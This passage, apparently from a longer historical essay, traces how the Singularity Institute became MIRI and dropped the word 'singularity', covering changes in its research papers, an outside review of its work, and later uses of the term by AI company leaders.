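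Both of Bostrom's reasons also appear in the Institute's discussions, but dropping "singularity" was a smaller change for him. Although he had spoken at the first Summit and advised the Institute, he had been writing about "superintelligence" since the 1990s, in papers such as "How Long Before Superintelligence?" He was already using that word before Kurzweil's book made "singularity" famous, and he used it again in 2014.

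The best-known university groups had never used "singularity" in their names. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005, more than seven years before the Singularity Institute became MIRI, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012. The Future of Life Institute, founded in the Boston area in 2014, also chose a name about humanity's prospects rather than a particular technology.

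"Singularity" would have been too narrow a name for these three groups, which all also studied or planned to study other dangers, such as engineered diseases and nuclear war. This is a simpler explanation for their names than a dislike of the word, though they may have disliked it. Only the Singularity Institute had to abandon a name. The others took superintelligence seriously without the word, and MIRI's new name brought it closer to them.

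Avoiding the word probably helped Bostrom with academic readers, but it did not completely protect him from its reputation. *The Singularity Prophets*, a hostile 2020 article in Current Affairs, discussed him alongside Kurzweil and credited him with making respectable the ideas that Kurzweil had popularised.

### The papers before and after 2013

The titles of the Institute's papers changed a good deal, as these examples show.

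| Before the new name | Under the new name |
|---|---|
| "Creating Friendly AI" (2001) | "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) |
| "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008) | "Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem" (2014) |
| "Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI" (2011) | "Corrigibility" (2015) |
| "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012) | "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (2015) |
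| "The Singularity and Machine Ethics" (2012) | "Inductive Coherence" (2016) |

Only one of the earlier titles contains "singularity". The Institute had used the word mainly in public, for its name, its conference and introductory writing such as *Facing the Singularity*. Its research papers already tended to discuss "Friendly AI" and the "intelligence explosion". The larger change was from papers about what AI might do to the world to papers about logic and decision-making.

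This change began with the November 2012 workshop, before the organisation took its new name. MIRI later explained that the four participants had worked on a problem about self-reference. A formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express the equivalent of "this sentence is false". The participants assigned probabilities to sentences instead of calling each one true or false. A system could then consistently describe its own probabilities, though not with perfect precision.

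They hoped that a similar approach would help with Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove, as a general rule, that everything it proves is true. An AI might be designed to switch on an improved version of itself only after proving that the new version reasons correctly. If both versions use the same proof system, the first cannot fully establish that the second is trustworthy.

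The titles had become technical, but the reason for studying the mathematics still came from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. An engineer building an ordinary program has little need to know whether it can verify that its successor is trustworthy, but the question is central if machines design better machines.

Specialists were not very impressed by the results. For its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy had advisers and outside academics assess five recent pieces of MIRI's work, four of them about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements too hard to check. It judged the whole output comparable to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because so few other people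 had worked on the problem for so long, but it had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years.

### Did only the label change?

One hostile commenter in the June thread argued that the Institute wanted a respectable name for an unchanged and eccentric idea. He thought the word "singularity" was a useful warning to donors about what they were paying for, and that a "Center for AI Safety" that did nothing about the safety of self-driving cars would mislead them. If anything, he thought the old name was too broad, because the Institute cared only about an extreme kind of singularity, in which one machine becomes vastly superhuman within weeks. Another reader disliked his tone but agreed that organisations look suspicious when they adopt a milder name.

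There is good evidence that the central idea stayed the same. When MIRI announced its new name, it said its mission was unchanged. MIRI (2013) repeated this in April and called the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence probably "the most significant event in human history". Later that year Yudkowsky published "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a paper on whether investment in a machine's intelligence would bring increasing or diminishing returns. In 2017 MIRI's main research agenda appeared in the academic book *The Technological Singularity*.

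The best reply is that an organisation is defined by its work as well as its beliefs, and MIRI's work had changed. With the Summit and the rationality training gone, donations to MIRI in 2013 paid for mathematicians rather than talks on personal genomics. MIRI also gave up associations that were never necessary to its argument, since a person can worry about self-improving machines without expecting to live forever or accepting Kurzweil's dates.

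The critic's complaint about "Center for AI Safety" also applies less well to the name the Institute chose. "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" does not imply that the organisation protects anyone, though donors could learn much less from it than from the old name. MIRI's website and appeals continued to describe the danger openly, so anyone who read them could find out what the organisation believed.

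MIRI's turn to research explains its choice of name better than it explains why "singularity" stayed out of use. In 2023 MIRI began to put public communication and policy first again, and in January 2024 it called for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If it had dropped "singularity" only because it was becoming a research group, it could have taken the word up again then. It wrote about "superintelligence" instead, which suggests that the associations of "singularity" still mattered, or that a better-known alternative had made the word unnecessary.

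### Who uses the word now

Leaders of AI companies have started using the word again. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", but that the change so far felt less strange than people might have expected. He expected AI to produce new insights in 2026 and thought robots might do useful work in the physical world a year later.

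Altman mixed all three senses that Yudkowsky had separated in 2007. The event horizon comes from Vinge, though Altman went on to predict what lay beyond it. He described AI helping researchers build better AI as an early form of self-improvement, which is Good's idea. He also argued, as Kurzweil might have, that progress follows a smooth exponential curve that looks steep ahead and flat behind. Altman did discuss the need to make AI act on people's long-term wishes, but his title makes the event sound much safer than the Institute ever expected it to be.

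In early January 2026 Musk wrote on X, "We have entered the Singularity." He was replying to the founder of an AI company who had done more programming over Christmas than in the previous ten years. Musk also called 2026 the year of the singularity. He did not define the word, so it is hard to know what would prove him wrong. Demis Hassabis was more cautious that June, saying that we were only in the "foothills" of the singularity.

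These men have less reason to worry about the word than the Institute had in 2012, because they already have money, famous products and the attention of researchers. The word's utopian associations may help a company promising a better future, but they make it harder to persuade governments that the technology could kill everyone.

MIRI now describes its subject as artificial superintelligence, or smarter-than-human AI, and regards human extinction as the likely result of building it with present methods. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made that case in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose subtitle refers to "superhuman AI". In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone writing for MIRI described the book and its publicity as something the organisation had never tried before. It had not run a book campaign on this scale, but it had put on a public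 conference for seven years.

Journalists have followed the change of vocabulary. Martin Kaste's 2011 NPR report on the Institute was headlined "The Singularity: Humanity's Last Invention?" His later report on people with the same fears, including MIRI's leaders, was headlined "As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh".
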